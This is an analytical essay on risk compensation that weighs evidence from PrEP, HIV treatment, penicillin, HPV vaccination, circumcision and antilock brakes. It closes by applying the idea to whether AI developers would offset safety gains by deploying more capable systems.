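Huebner and colleagues surveyed young gay and bisexual men in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas in 1998–99 and again in 2000–01. According to aidsmap's *Risky sex leads to treatment optimism, not the other way round*, men who were optimistic about treatment in the first survey were no more likely to report risky sex in the second, but men who reported risky sex in the first were more optimistic in the second. This suggests the behaviour led to the optimism. But 837 men answered the first survey and only 561 the second, and an effect lasting a few months could have disappeared within two years.

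Stolte, Dukers and colleagues (2004), in *Homosexual men change to risky sex when perceiving less threat of HIV/AIDS*, questioned 217 HIV-negative men in Amsterdam every six months to find those who changed from protected to unprotected sex with casual partners. The more a man agreed that HIV had become less of a threat, the more likely he was to start having unprotected receptive sex (odds ratio 1.60, interval 1.16 to 2.22). These men had been using condoms, so they had no recent unprotected sex with casual partners to excuse, which makes this better evidence that the belief came before the behaviour.

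Even so, treatment optimism probably cannot explain a large change across a whole community, because most of the Amsterdam men disagreed that HIV was less threatening, that safe sex had become less necessary or that treatment was close to a cure. The abstract reports a clear link for only one of the three beliefs and only one of the two kinds of sex studied, so chance may also have played a part.

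People who start treatment often become more careful. In Uganda, they were 50–70% less likely to engage in risky sex. Over seven years in South Africa, the odds of unprotected sex after starting treatment were 0.4 times the odds before, and the odds of having several partners were 0.2 times as high. Doyle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *Effects of HIV antiretroviral therapy on sexual and injecting risk-taking behavior*. An early version of their meta-analysis linked treatment to less sexual risk-taking, according to NATAP, an HIV treatment information service. Doyle and colleagues suggest that patients get prevention advice along with advice about their drugs. As in many of the PrEP studies, this makes it hard to know how people would behave if they received only the drugs.

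### New infections among gay men

Treatment might affect many more people than those who receive it. To study this wider effect, Phillips, Cambiano and colleagues (2013), in *Increased HIV Incidence in Men Who Have Sex with Men*, built a computer simulation of the British HIV epidemic. They ran it 10,000 times with different assumptions and kept the runs that best matched records of diagnoses, deaths, treatment and viral loads.

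In these versions, the share of men who in a given year had condomless sex with a partner not known to have HIV rose from 35% to 44% after effective treatment arrived, a relative increase of 26%. New infections rose from 0.30 per 100 person-years in 1990–97 to 0.53 in 2006–10. Phillips and colleagues then changed one part of the history at a time to estimate how many infections would have occurred in 2006–10.

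| Simulated history | New infections per 100 person-years, 2006–10 |
|---|---|
| What happened | 0.53 |
| No treatment, same rise in condomless sex | 0.89 |
| Treatment for everyone as soon as they are diagnosed | 0.36 |
| Much more HIV testing | 0.40 |
| Much more testing, and treatment at diagnosis | 0.20 |
| No condom use after 2000 | 2.78 |

Treatment therefore reduced infections by about 40%, from 0.89 to 0.53, yet there were still more infections than before it existed.

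If infections would have stayed at 0.30 without treatment or any change in behaviour, treatment alone would have lowered the rate to about 0.18, a reduction of 0.12. The actual rate was 0.53. On these assumptions, riskier behaviour raised the rate by roughly 0.35, almost three times the reduction expected from treatment.

With a 40% cut in risk and a 26% rise in exposure, the simple formula gives a much smaller offset of 39%. But that formula describes one person's risk and assumes the number of infected partners stays the same. Over a decade, each extra infection can cause others, so a modest change in behaviour can have a large effect on the epidemic. The 26% figure also measures only how many men had any condomless sex, not how often they had it.

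The estimate of almost 300% is an upper limit on the offset caused by treatment, and the true figure may be much lower, because the estimate attributes the whole change in behaviour to treatment. The simulation does not test whether treatment caused men to use condoms less. *Tracking elimination of HIV transmission in men who have sex with men* mentions that sexualised drug use also became more common in these years and that men could find partners more easily online. Infections might have risen for these reasons even if nobody had become less afraid of HIV. The rise in condomless sex is also partly an inference, since the simulation could not match the records without it, though surveys and rising rates of other STIs also suggest a rise.

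The simulation does help explain why Crepaz and colleagues found no extra risk among treated people while infections rose. In it, undiagnosed men caused about 82% of new infections in 2010, while men who had taken HIV treatment caused about 7%. aidsmap's *Increased rates of unprotected sex among undiagnosed gay men wipe out benefits* describes two other models in which infections also rose mainly because undiagnosed men had more unprotected sex. Cassell and colleagues worried about people like these, who hear of a protection without receiving it. The undiagnosed men may have feared HIV less because treatment existed, but their own virus was untreated, so they were as infectious as anyone had been before 1996.

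Something similar seems to have happened in San Francisco. aidsmap's *HAART reduces HIV infectivity by over 60%* describes research by Porco and colleagues, who found that HIV became much less infectious among gay men in the city after treatment arrived, but new infections did not fall. They suggest that more unsafe sex may have offset the benefit. Exposure would have had to rise by 150% to cancel a 60% cut in infectivity, though some of that rise could have come from more men with HIV surviving rather than from changes in behaviour.

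HIV treatment could have done more good than harm even if it led to more infections. Lakdawalla and colleagues start from the fact that treatment reduced deaths from HIV, and people infected after 1996 could expect to live far longer than those infected earlier. The harm they claim is to people without HIV, who faced a greater chance of catching a less deadly disease.

### When the virus can no longer be passed on

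Most early research counted any sex without a condom as risky, which made sense when researchers did not know how far treatment reduced transmission. In 2004, aidsmap still warned that people with undetectable virus could infect others, and Crepaz and colleagues wanted prevention campaigns to include that warning.

*Implementing a Status-Neutral Approach to HIV in the Asia-Pacific* traces how the evidence has since changed. In 2008 a Swiss commission declared that people on effective treatment, with fully suppressed virus and no other STI, do not transmit HIV sexually. Many researchers thought the evidence was too weak. Three years later a randomised trial, mostly of heterosexual couples, found that starting treatment early cut transmission between partners by 96%. The European PARTNER study then followed couples who had sex without condoms while the partner with HIV had a suppressed viral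 load. It recorded no transmission within a couple, which the researchers checked by comparing the viruses' genes.

A second phase added more gay couples, who reported 76,088 acts of condomless anal sex, according to *Sexually transmitted infections and HIV in the era of antiretroviral treatment*. *Risk of sexual transmission of HIV*, a Canadian review, pools this phase with other studies and again finds no transmissions, with an interval for the transmission rate of 0 to 0.10 per 100 person-years.

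A man whose HIV is suppressed therefore adds essentially nothing to his partner's risk of infection with the virus when he stops using condoms. Surveys that count him as taking a risk will report risk compensation where there is no extra danger from HIV. Later researchers have tried to avoid this. *Sexual risk behaviour among people living with HIV*, based on a French survey, classifies sex by whether it could transmit the virus, much as the Australian surveys do.

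Crepaz and colleagues treated the belief that a low viral load reduces transmission as a possible cause of danger, but the discovery showed that the belief was correct. Acting on it was still risky in the late 1990s, because many treated people did not have suppressed virus. In the studies that measured viral load, a median of only 37% of patients had undetectable virus. Some laboratories also counted anything below 500 copies per millilitre as undetectable, while PARTNER used a limit of 200.

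Other infections remain unprotected risks. In the first phase of PARTNER, 17–18% of the gay and bisexual men caught another STI.

### Penicillin and the fear of syphilis

Before penicillin, syphilis was about as deadly in the United States as AIDS was at its worst. BMJ's *Was the “sexual revolution” triggered by the decline of syphilis?* reports 15 syphilis deaths per 100,000 people in 1939, compared with 16.2 AIDS deaths per 100,000 in 1995. Doctors began using penicillin against syphilis in 1943, and a large public health campaign followed. New cases fell by 95% between 1947 and 1957, according to Popular Science's *Did Penicillin Kickstart The Sexual Revolution?*.

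Andrew Francis, an economist at Emory University, argued in 2013 that penicillin started the sexual revolution. According to Emory University (2013), he reasoned that penicillin made risky sex less dangerous, so people had more of it, just as they buy more of a product when its price falls. The expected harm from syphilis to someone considering a new partner is the chance of catching it multiplied by how much harm it would do. Penicillin reduced both, since curing people also stopped them infecting others.

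Francis had no surveys that tracked sexual behaviour through the period, so he used national statistics on gonorrhoea, births outside marriage and births to teenagers from the 1930s to the 1970s as substitutes. Clark (2013) reported in the university's press release that all three began to rise sharply in the mid- to late 1950s, as syphilis reached its lowest point. KCUR (2013) described the correlation with the fall in syphilis deaths as almost perfect in a radio report.

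Each of these measures can change for reasons other than riskier sex. Reported gonorrhoea may rise when a cure gives people a reason to see a doctor. Births outside marriage depend on contraception, on abortion and on whether couples marry when the woman becomes pregnant. Many teenage mothers in the 1950s were married, so more teenage births could reflect earlier marriage. Still, all three measures rose at about the same time. That would be a coincidence if the causes were unrelated, and more sex outside marriage could explain all three increases.

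### Could something else have caused the change?

NHPR (2013) reports Francis's view that the sexual revolution was well under way by the time regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. On that timeline, the pill may have helped the revolution continue but could not have started it, although it is the usual explanation. Abortion did not become legal nationwide until 1973.

The Second World War is harder to rule out. It separated families and sent millions of young men abroad, but it ended about ten years before the increase that Francis describes, so a direct effect should have appeared sooner. An indirect effect is possible, since children who grew up during the war were becoming teenagers in the 1950s.

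Changing social norms are the most serious rival explanation. Young people in the 1950s had more money, cars and privacy than their parents had had, and attitudes to sex may have been changing for reasons unrelated to disease. Francis accepts that other forces also shaped the period, but maintains that penicillin started the change. Some doctors at the time feared that penicillin would encourage immorality, but their warnings are not evidence that it did.

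An almost perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Any two quantities that follow straight lines over time are perfectly correlated, whether or not they are connected. Syphilis deaths fell for years while television ownership rose, and a graph of those two would look just as convincing. Francis used decades of figures, but they come from one country that got penicillin once, so there is only one event to learn from.

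The measures of risky sex also rose later than expected. If people respond to the danger of sex as they respond to prices, risky sex should have increased throughout the late 1940s and early 1950s, while syphilis was becoming rarer and less deadly. The measures did not rise until the disease had reached its low point. People may have needed several years to notice that the danger had passed, but a theory that allows a delay of any length can fit many different patterns of behaviour.

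A comparison between groups would be a better test. In 1939, syphilis killed 72.5 of every 100,000 black men, almost five times the rate for the whole population. If fear of syphilis had been restraining people's sexual behaviour, that behaviour should have changed most in the groups and places where the disease had been most common. Changes in norms or prosperity could produce the same result only if they followed the same pattern. Lakdawalla and colleagues used differences between states for a similar reason, which makes their evidence stronger, despite its problems.

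Even if Francis is right about behaviour, the increase in risky sex did not cancel penicillin's benefit against syphilis. Most of the fall in cases came before that increase. After a 95% fall, a doubling of exposure would offset only about 5% of the benefit. As with HIV in Britain, the true loss could be larger because infections spread, but penicillin also made each new case curable.

This calculation does not include the extra gonorrhoea or the extra births. Penicillin could cure gonorrhoea, so the extra cases did less harm than they would have a generation earlier, but it did not prevent pregnancy. Francis's figures do not show how many of the additional births were unwanted, and there is no agreed way to subtract them from the lives that penicillin saved.

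## What separates the cases with and without offsetting

Gay men used condoms less once they had PrEP, and riskier sex also followed HIV treatment and perhaps penicillin. Girls' sexual behavior showed no measurable change after the HPV vaccine, and men's changed little if at all after circumcision. Road-safety researchers have tried for decades to predict which protections lead people to take more risks, and some of their rules work for sexual health while others fail badly.

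### Hedlund's four conditions

In 2000 Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. Vrolix (2006) explains them in a Belgian literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. To compensate, people must notice the measure, and it must affect them, for example by making driving easier or making them feel safer. They must also have a reason to change their behaviour, such as wanting to arrive sooner, and be free to change it. Drivers mostly are free to, because the police rarely enforce traffic laws strictly.

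Hedlund claims that compensation is unlikely if any one of these four conditions is missing, not that people will compensate whenever all four are present. Bjoernskau similarly argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that motives are necessary but not sufficient for people to adapt. A case in which all four conditions hold and nobody compensates therefore doesn't refute Hedlund, but it does limit how useful the conditions are for prediction.

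Vrolix also describes six factors proposed by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, three of which add to Hedlund's list. Elvik expects people to compensate more if they had already adapted to the danger, so drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up again once it is wider. Elvik also expects more compensation when a measure has a large effect, and when it prevents accidents rather than making them less harmful.

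### Antilock brakes in taxis

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer on a slippery road. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested them in Munich in the 1980s, starting when few cars had them. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. Based on Wilde's theory, they hypothesized that the brakes would not reduce accidents, because drivers would become less cautious. The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. According to Vrolix, the drivers with antilock brakes also drove faster, turned more sharply and kept less accurately to their lanes.

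Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, interprets the same experiment more favourably. The two groups had different kinds of crashes, and the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. If so, the brakes still reduced harm somewhat, even though drivers offset the whole reduction in the number of accidents. But Vrolix reports that a year of the taxi company's accident records showed no difference in severity.

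Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found a similar response among taxi drivers observed on the road in Oslo. According to Vrolix, taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. The researchers had predicted that drivers would compensate more for brakes than for airbags, and the results matched this prediction. Unlike the Munich experiment, this was an observational comparison, and a driver who likes to follow closely may prefer a car with better brakes.

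American evidence is harder to interpret. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reported that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the advantage of antilock brakes. But when NHTSA studied drivers on real roads, those with antilock brakes did not drive faster, brake harder or accelerate faster than those without them.

Crash figures can show an offset even if nobody takes more risks, because a car that stops sooner is easier to hit from behind. In data from five states, Evans found that antilock brakes cut the risk of hitting the car ahead on wet roads by 32% but increased the risk of being hit from behind by 30%.

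### The cases side by side

The table compares the two taxi studies with the cases from sexual health. It splits Hedlund's third condition, a reason to change, into two columns. One shows whether fear had been keeping people from something they wanted to do, and the other shows whether they had been putting up with a precaution they disliked.

| Case | Noticed? | Felt safer? | Had fear restrained them? | Disliked precaution to drop? | Free to change? | Cut in target risk | Advice or testing? | Who chose it? | Main unprotected risks | Result |
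|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine at school | Briefly | Some girls | Doubtful | Little | Partly | 80% | Unclear | Mostly parents | Pregnancy, other STIs | No rise found |
| Circumcision in Africa | Yes | In Kenya, not in Rakai | Some men | Condoms | Yes | 59% | Yes | The men | Pregnancy, HIV in partners | Little or no change |
| PrEP, placebo-controlled trials | Yes | Few | Probably | Condoms | Yes | 44% in iPrEx | Yes | Volunteers | Other STIs | No rise found |
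| PrEP, routine use | Yes | Probably | Yes | Condoms | Yes | 86% in PROUD | Yes | The users | Other STIs | Condom use fell, and so did HIV |
| Condoms at school | Yes | Not measured | Doubtful | Other contraceptives | Mostly | 90% for HIV | Some schools | The students | Some pregnancies | No clear rise in sex; more births in one study |
| HIV treatment, gay men | From the news | Some men | Yes | Condoms | Yes | About 60% at first | Mainly patients | Patients, not the men around them | Other STIs | Condomless sex and HIV rose |
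| Penicillin | From publicity | Not measured | Assumed | Unclear | Partly | 95% | Public campaign | Doctors and patients | Pregnancy | Gonorrhoea and births rose; cause disputed |
| Antilock brakes, Munich | When braking | Yes | Probably | Slower driving | Yes | 10–15% predicted | None reported | Chance | Crashes that brakes cannot prevent | No fewer accidents |
| Antilock brakes, Oslo | When braking | Not reported | Probably | Keeping a distance | Yes | Not measured | None reported | Unclear | Crashes that brakes cannot prevent | Closer following |

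Many of these entries are judgements made with knowledge of how each case turned out. Because the vaccine did not change girls' behaviour, it is easy to decide that they barely noticed it. If chlamydia had risen in Ontario, the same three injections at school might seem memorable. There are also more explanations than cases, so some combination of columns would sort the results correctly even if none of the explanations mattered.

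### What people notice and what they believe

Circumcision shows that noticing a protection is not enough to cause risk compensation. A man can hardly overlook the operation or its lasting result, yet the trials and Kenya's public programme found little or no compensation. HIV treatment suggests that people may also compensate without noticing a protection themselves. Most of the new infections in the British simulation came from undiagnosed men, who had no pills to notice and could only have heard that treatment existed.

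Whether people felt safer explains more of the difference between the cases. Few iPrEx participants both believed they had the drug and thought it highly effective, so most had little reason to compensate. Once men knew that PrEP worked, many stopped using condoms. Dunn and Glidden had tied compensation to such beliefs in 2015, and STIs rose more in later studies. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one therefore has some support from evidence that came after it was proposed.

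A test-track experiment also suggests that belief matters. In this Canadian study of 81 drivers, described by Vrolix, those who had been shown how much control antilock brakes gave them drove faster round a curve than those who had not. NHTSA's on-road study found no such difference, perhaps because drivers in ordinary traffic seldom brake hard enough to feel the system working.

Feeling safer is not enough to make people take more risks. Circumcised men in Kenya's programme felt much safer but did not become less careful than other men. In Malawi, circumcised men did not take more risks after learning that they were partly protected. Vaccinated girls who wrongly believed they were safer from other STIs were less likely than other girls to start having sex.

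People may also need to have experienced the danger without the protection before they offset it. In a go-kart experiment that Vrolix summarises, drivers sped up significantly if they first drove without a seat belt and then put one on. A man who starts PrEP at 30 may remember years of worrying about HIV tests, while a girl vaccinated at 12 usually has no sexual experience from before the vaccine. This explanation fits both cases, though it was not designed for either. It fails for circumcision, since most of the men had been sexually active before the operation.

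### Precautions that people would like to drop

For many gay men, HIV was the main reason to use condoms, because sex between men carries no risk of pregnancy. Treatment had already weakened that reason, and PrEP removed most of it. As in Elvik's example of the narrow road, people had adapted to a danger and stopped adapting when it shrank.

A heterosexual young woman who has had the HPV vaccine still needs protection against pregnancy and chlamydia, and fear of HPV probably never delayed her first sexual experience. Most of the Kenyan women offered PrEP at family planning clinics were not using condoms beforehand, so they had no condom use to reduce, and the women's behaviour did not clearly change. Students in Massachusetts could drop other contraceptives, and fewer of them relied only on those methods at schools that offered condoms.

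Circumcision is again hard to explain. By the end of the Kisumu trial, more than a third of the circumcised men always used condoms, so they had a precaution to give up and a reason to give it up. Kerwin's experiment in southern Malawi also showed that news about HIV risk could influence behaviour in the region. On this explanation alone, circumcised men should have compensated more than they did.

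The strength of the protection may explain the difference. After circumcision, which cuts a man's risk by 59%, a condom still prevents 41% as much HIV as it did before. With daily PrEP, which modelling suggests cuts risk by 96–99%, a condom prevents only 1–4% as much as before. Someone who dislikes condoms therefore has a much better reason to stop using them when taking PrEP. Circumcision programmes also warned men that the protection was partial, which is true and easy to understand.

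Whether people take more risks also depends on which dangers remain. An HPV vaccine should not change behaviour much if people still worry about pregnancy. If the main remaining danger is gonorrhoea, which antibiotics can usually cure, fear of it may not be enough to keep men using condoms. Penicillin fits this explanation less well. It did nothing to prevent pregnancy, yet births outside marriage rose. Francis's theory requires that many people risked pregnancy, which had serious consequences, because syphilis was no longer a serious threat.

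Researchers proposed most of these explanations of sexual behaviour after seeing the results. Traeger and colleagues, for instance, suggested that compensation was most prominent among men already taking risks, but only after they had seen which men changed. A fair test would require predicting in advance who will drop which precautions. One such prediction is that PrEP should reduce condom use more among gay men who use condoms only to prevent HIV than among couples who also use them to avoid pregnancy.

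In Sydney, consistent condom use collapsed as PrEP came into routine use. Fashion may account for part of this, but PrEP very likely contributed. The lack of offsetting in other cases therefore can't be explained simply by supposing that desire and habit leave little room for calculation in sex.

### Why small benefits are easier to cancel

Elvik expects larger safety effects to produce more compensation. That fits PrEP and circumcision, but not every case in the table. It doesn't explain why the highly effective HPV vaccine has produced no detectable change in behaviour, or why drivers responded strongly to antilock brakes, which offered much less protection.

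How much of a benefit people lose depends on the size of the benefit as well as on how much they compensate. Evans cites a study predicting that fitting every German car with antilock brakes could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. By the earlier formula, an 11 to 18% rise in exposure would cancel that benefit. The circumcised men at Orange Farm reported about 17% more sexual contacts than the controls, which offset roughly 9% of their protection. The same increase in risky driving would cancel all or nearly all of the benefit of the brakes.

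The Munich result may depend more on antilock brakes being a modest improvement than on taxi drivers being unusually reckless. A driver can also adjust his speed or following distance by tiny amounts all day, saving a little time with each adjustment, whereas condom use changes in larger steps. A taxi driver can easily use up 10% of a safety margin this way without deciding to do anything dangerous.

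The protections that give people the most reason to drop a precaution are often the ones whose benefit is hardest to cancel, because they are highly effective. PrEP gives men a strong reason to stop using condoms, but it reduced HIV infections by 86% in the PROUD trial, so their exposure to HIV would have to rise about sevenfold to cancel the benefit.

This arithmetic assumes that the people who change their behaviour are protected. HIV treatment is the worst case in the table because many of the people who changed their behaviour were not. Treatment did not reduce the risk for undiagnosed men, so any increase in exposure raised it. Cassell and colleagues worried about people who hear of a protection without receiving it, and this explanation for serious offsetting has held up better than any other.

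Road safety has a related problem, because a seat belt protects the driver but not the cyclist he hits. In Harvey and Durbin's analysis of Britain's 1983 seat belt law, as described by Vrolix, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause, but if drivers did become less careful, much of the resulting harm fell on people the belts did not protect.

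### Advice, choice and the kind of protection

Several of the trials that found no compensation included intensive counselling, which may have prevented it. Teenage births rose in communities where schools gave out condoms without requiring counselling, which fits this explanation. But PrEP users see a clinician every few months, and many still stopped using condoms. Counselling does not easily explain the Malawi result either, because the researchers gave the circumcised men information but did not enrol them in a programme of repeated advice. Regular testing probably limits the harm from extra exposure more than it prevents the exposure.

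Another suggestion is that people compensate less when they choose a protection themselves. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who aimed to stop completely at 80% of intersections. At one store the drivers helped set this goal, and at another the managers imposed it. Both groups met the goal, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues add that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further away from others than people without masks did.

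The mask example could easily reflect selection, since people who wear masks voluntarily are probably cautious in other ways. The drivers' example is better, but it compares only two stores. The idea also fits the main cases poorly. PrEP users and circumcised men both chose their protection, but many PrEP users compensated and most circumcised men did not. Parents usually decided on the HPV vaccine, and their daughters did not compensate.

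People may compensate more when they start using a protection they had been refusing. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment with drivers who habitually did not wear seat belts. When they wore one at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. If committed non-users respond most strongly, a law requiring them to use a protection may produce more compensation than was seen among earlier volunteers. The article's writer, who had worked on the go-kart study, still thinks compensation does not cancel the benefit of safety equipment.

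Elvik's distinction between preventing accidents and reducing their severity does not predict where offsetting occurred in sexual health. HIV treatment and penicillin made infection much less harmful to the person who had it, and riskier behaviour followed both. The HPV vaccine and circumcision prevent infection, and behaviour changed little after either. The comparison is imperfect because treatment also made people less infectious, but his rule would have predicted nearly the reverse of what happened.

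Whether people offset a protection may depend on whether they feel its effect immediately. Vrolix reports the view that drivers respond to brakes because they feel the difference at once, but don't notice an airbag until they crash. Almost no sexual-health protection gives such immediate feedback. This explanation is also disputed for driving, since American injury insurance claims often rose, relative to those for other cars, after manufacturers fitted airbags.

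### Is the concept itself harmful?

Many public-health researchers think the search for such rules rests on a mistaken premise. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) argues that the idea of risk compensation does more damage than the behaviour itself, because it delays effective measures. The paper responded to fears that people wearing face masks would stop washing their hands or keeping their distance. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization had warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could create a false sense of security.

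The older debate about sexual health contributed to these fears. *Re: Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, a letter to the *BMJ*, cited the 2000 and 2006 articles on condoms and HIV prevention and suggested that masks might defeat their own purpose.

Mantzari and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of four protections often said to encourage risk-taking: bicycle and ski helmets, circumcision, PrEP and the HPV vaccine. None of the most recent reviews found evidence of risk compensation. They also examined six randomised trials of masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People in the mask groups did not wash their hands less, and in two trials they reported washing them more. The researchers concluded that the idea of risk compensation should be abandoned.

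The mask trials support a narrower conclusion. They were not designed to test compensation, and none of the reviews that Mantzari and colleagues searched included a study of physical distancing. In three of the six trials, people who received masks also got soap or hand sanitiser, so a comparison with the untreated group cannot isolate the effect of the mask. Mantzari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies of distancing.

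Their treatment of PrEP is weaker. A review of observational studies found compensation and a newer review of randomised trials did not, and they give the trials more weight because trials are less prone to bias. Most PrEP trials were placebo-controlled, so comparing their two arms could not detect compensation, and they do not deserve the extra weight that trials would for most questions. Even in those trials, the relative risk for all bacterial STIs combined was 1.14, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.34.

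Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Mantzari and colleagues treat risk compensation as another name for homeostasis and judge it by the average outcome in a population. By that standard, PrEP did not lead to risk compensation in Sydney, because HIV fell even as men gave up condoms. They accept that one protective behaviour may weaken another in some people and that partial compensation might occur under some conditions, but argue that it is unlikely to cancel the benefit or make things worse. Most of the sexual-health evidence supports them on the risk each intervention targets. The main exception is HIV infections among gay men after 1996. An average for HIV alone also leaves out the extra chlamydia among PrEP users.

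A rough comparison suggests that the fear that the HPV vaccine encourages riskier sex has probably done more harm than any riskier sex the vaccine caused. In the surveys that Kasting and colleagues reviewed, 3–6% of parents gave riskier sex as a reason for refusing the vaccine. If these were 3–6% of all parents and they had no other reason, their refusal would reduce the programme's benefit against cancer by 3–6%. The largest increase in exposure compatible with the pregnancy data from Ontario would reduce it by 4–5%, but the best estimate is that exposure did not increase.

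Seat belts are an older example of the same argument. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* describes how John Adams, a supporter of Wilde's theory, opposed Britain's seat belt law because he expected it to lead drivers to endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament passed the law but required scientific studies of its effects. Pfafferott reports that two years later the results showed Adams's fears had not come true, although Harvey and Durbin's figures for pedestrians and cyclists leave more room for doubt. In either case, Parliament was sensible to treat the warning as a reason to measure the outcome rather than delay the law.

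Other researchers still use the concept. *Behavioral risk compensation and the efficacy of nonpharmacological interventions* (Kacelnik and Kacelnik, 2021) presents a quantitative model for assessing pandemic measures quickly. Mantzari and colleagues would rather drop the term and study more broadly how protective behaviours affect one another, since wearing a mask might also remind people to keep their distance. Such research would still have to estimate how often one precaution displaces another.

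### Could weak measurement explain the pattern?

Perhaps people compensate in every case, and researchers miss it when they measure poorly. This is plausible for the school condom programmes, whose surveys had serious gaps. Poor measurement is also the most likely reason that placebo-controlled PrEP trials found no compensation while studies of routine use found a good deal.

Insensitive measurement does not explain the circumcision result. The Kisumu trial detected a gap of five percentage points in consistent condom use after two years. Among PrEP users in Seattle, the share who never used condoms rose by 14 points in nine months, and a change of that size would have been obvious in the circumcision trial. The Ontario study, which relied on medical records, could have missed a small rise in pregnancies and infections, but not one as large as the 59% rise in the odds of rectal chlamydia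 after men started PrEP.

Mantzari and colleagues suspect that observational studies overstate compensation, since they report it more often than experiments do. This is a fair criticism of the evidence on penicillin, which comes from national trends in one country, and of part of the evidence on HIV treatment. But results are mixed even among experiments that assigned protection at random and in which people knew they had it. Taxi drivers in Munich compensated, and some men in PROUD had more condomless sex with many partners. Circumcised men changed little, and sex workers in Dakar reported no drop in condom use.

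Differences in study design explain some but not all of the contrast. The best remaining explanation is that people compensate when a protection makes a precaution they dislike nearly pointless. This explanation has not been strongly tested. PROUD could have done so if it had included men who always used condoms.

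## Whether AI developers would offset gains in safety

AI developers meet all four of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. Their staff notice safety gains and often produce them. These gains affect what developers can sell, developers can profit from using them, and developers decide what to train and release. But circumcised men in Kenya seem to have met the same conditions without becoming less careful, so meeting them shows only that developers could compensate.

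The health cases suggest it is more useful to ask whether a protection makes a disliked precaution nearly pointless. Developers take several precautions that cost them money. They delay releases to run tests, limit who can use a system, and ask people to approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that can act by, for example, running code or sending messages. If a new technique makes misbehaviour rare, each of these precautions prevents less harm but costs as much as before. The closest health case is therefore PrEP in routine use, which many men substituted for condoms.

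Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this method made AI more reliable and so may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. The essay offers this as an illustration and has no data on what the companies would otherwise have released.

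Developers may also do less safety work when outside researchers do it for them. The essay calls this crowding out and treats it separately from risk compensation, but either response could cancel a safety gain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the adapters can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

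### Where the comparison with patients fails

A man who stops using condoms when he starts PrEP mainly risks his own health, although he may pass on other infections. A company that releases a dangerous AI system might lose customers or face lawsuits, but most of the victims could be people who never used it. The company therefore starts with less reason to be careful than the man does.

AI developers face competitive pressure that men taking PrEP don't. A cautious company can lose customers to a rival that uses the same safety gain to release a more powerful product, and governments may fear losing a war.

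Patients can also add only so much risk. Once they stop using condoms, they can't reduce their use any further, and the PrEP studies found little sign that men sought more partners. AI developers have more room to offset a safety gain, because they can use it to build a far more powerful system than they would otherwise have considered, and they may keep doing so for years.

Finally, health researchers can average over thousands of patients, but only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems. If one of these companies could cause a worldwide disaster, the others' caution would offer little reassurance.

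### How strongly deployment responds

Let *r* be the risk per unit of capability deployed, where "capability deployed" covers both how powerful AI systems are and how widely people use them. Suppose that deployment varies as *r*<sup>−*k*</sup>, so developers deploy more as the risk per unit falls. Total risk is then

*r* × *r*<sup>−*k*</sup> = *r*<sup>1−*k*</sup>.

The number *k* measures how strongly developers respond. The table shows what happens when a safety gain halves *r*.

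| *k* | Capability deployed, compared with before | Total risk, compared with before | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 183% |

We can roughly estimate *k* for some of the earlier cases. At Orange Farm, circumcised men had about 17% more sexual contacts after an operation that cut their risk per contact by about 66%, which gives a *k* of 0.15. In the simulation of HIV treatment in Britain, the share of men having condomless sex rose by 26% while treatment cut infections by about 40%. That gives a *k* of 0.45 if treatment caused the whole rise and we leave out the further infections that each new case led to. For the Munich taxi drivers, whose accidents did not fall, *k* was about 1. We can't infer *k* for AI companies from these figures, but judging by these cases, a value of 1 would be an unusually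 strong response.

In the health cases, the benefit of a highly effective protection was hard to cancel. This would not hold for AI if *k* stays at 1. A discovery that cut risk per unit by 95% would then lead developers to deploy twenty times as much, leaving total risk unchanged. They could hardly do this in a month, because chips and customers are limited, but they might over several years.

The formula also assumes that risk rises in proportion to capability. If it rises with the square of capability, because more powerful systems can do disproportionate damage, a *k* of 0.5 cancels the whole benefit. Even if risk is only proportional to capability, a *k* of 0.5 raises total risk by 41% when developers think a technique has halved the risk but it has done nothing.

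A safety gain would still have value if it were fully offset. At a *k* of 1, halving the risk per unit gives people twice as much AI for the same total risk, and some would welcome that.

### What a developer still has to gain

The value of *k* depends partly on how much developers can still gain from greater capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep scaling up their technology, although each step could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the firms can see each other's decisions, neither scales past the point where the next step's percentage gain in profit no longer exceeds its risk of disaster. A safety gain lowers the risk per step, so it takes more scaling to reach this point.

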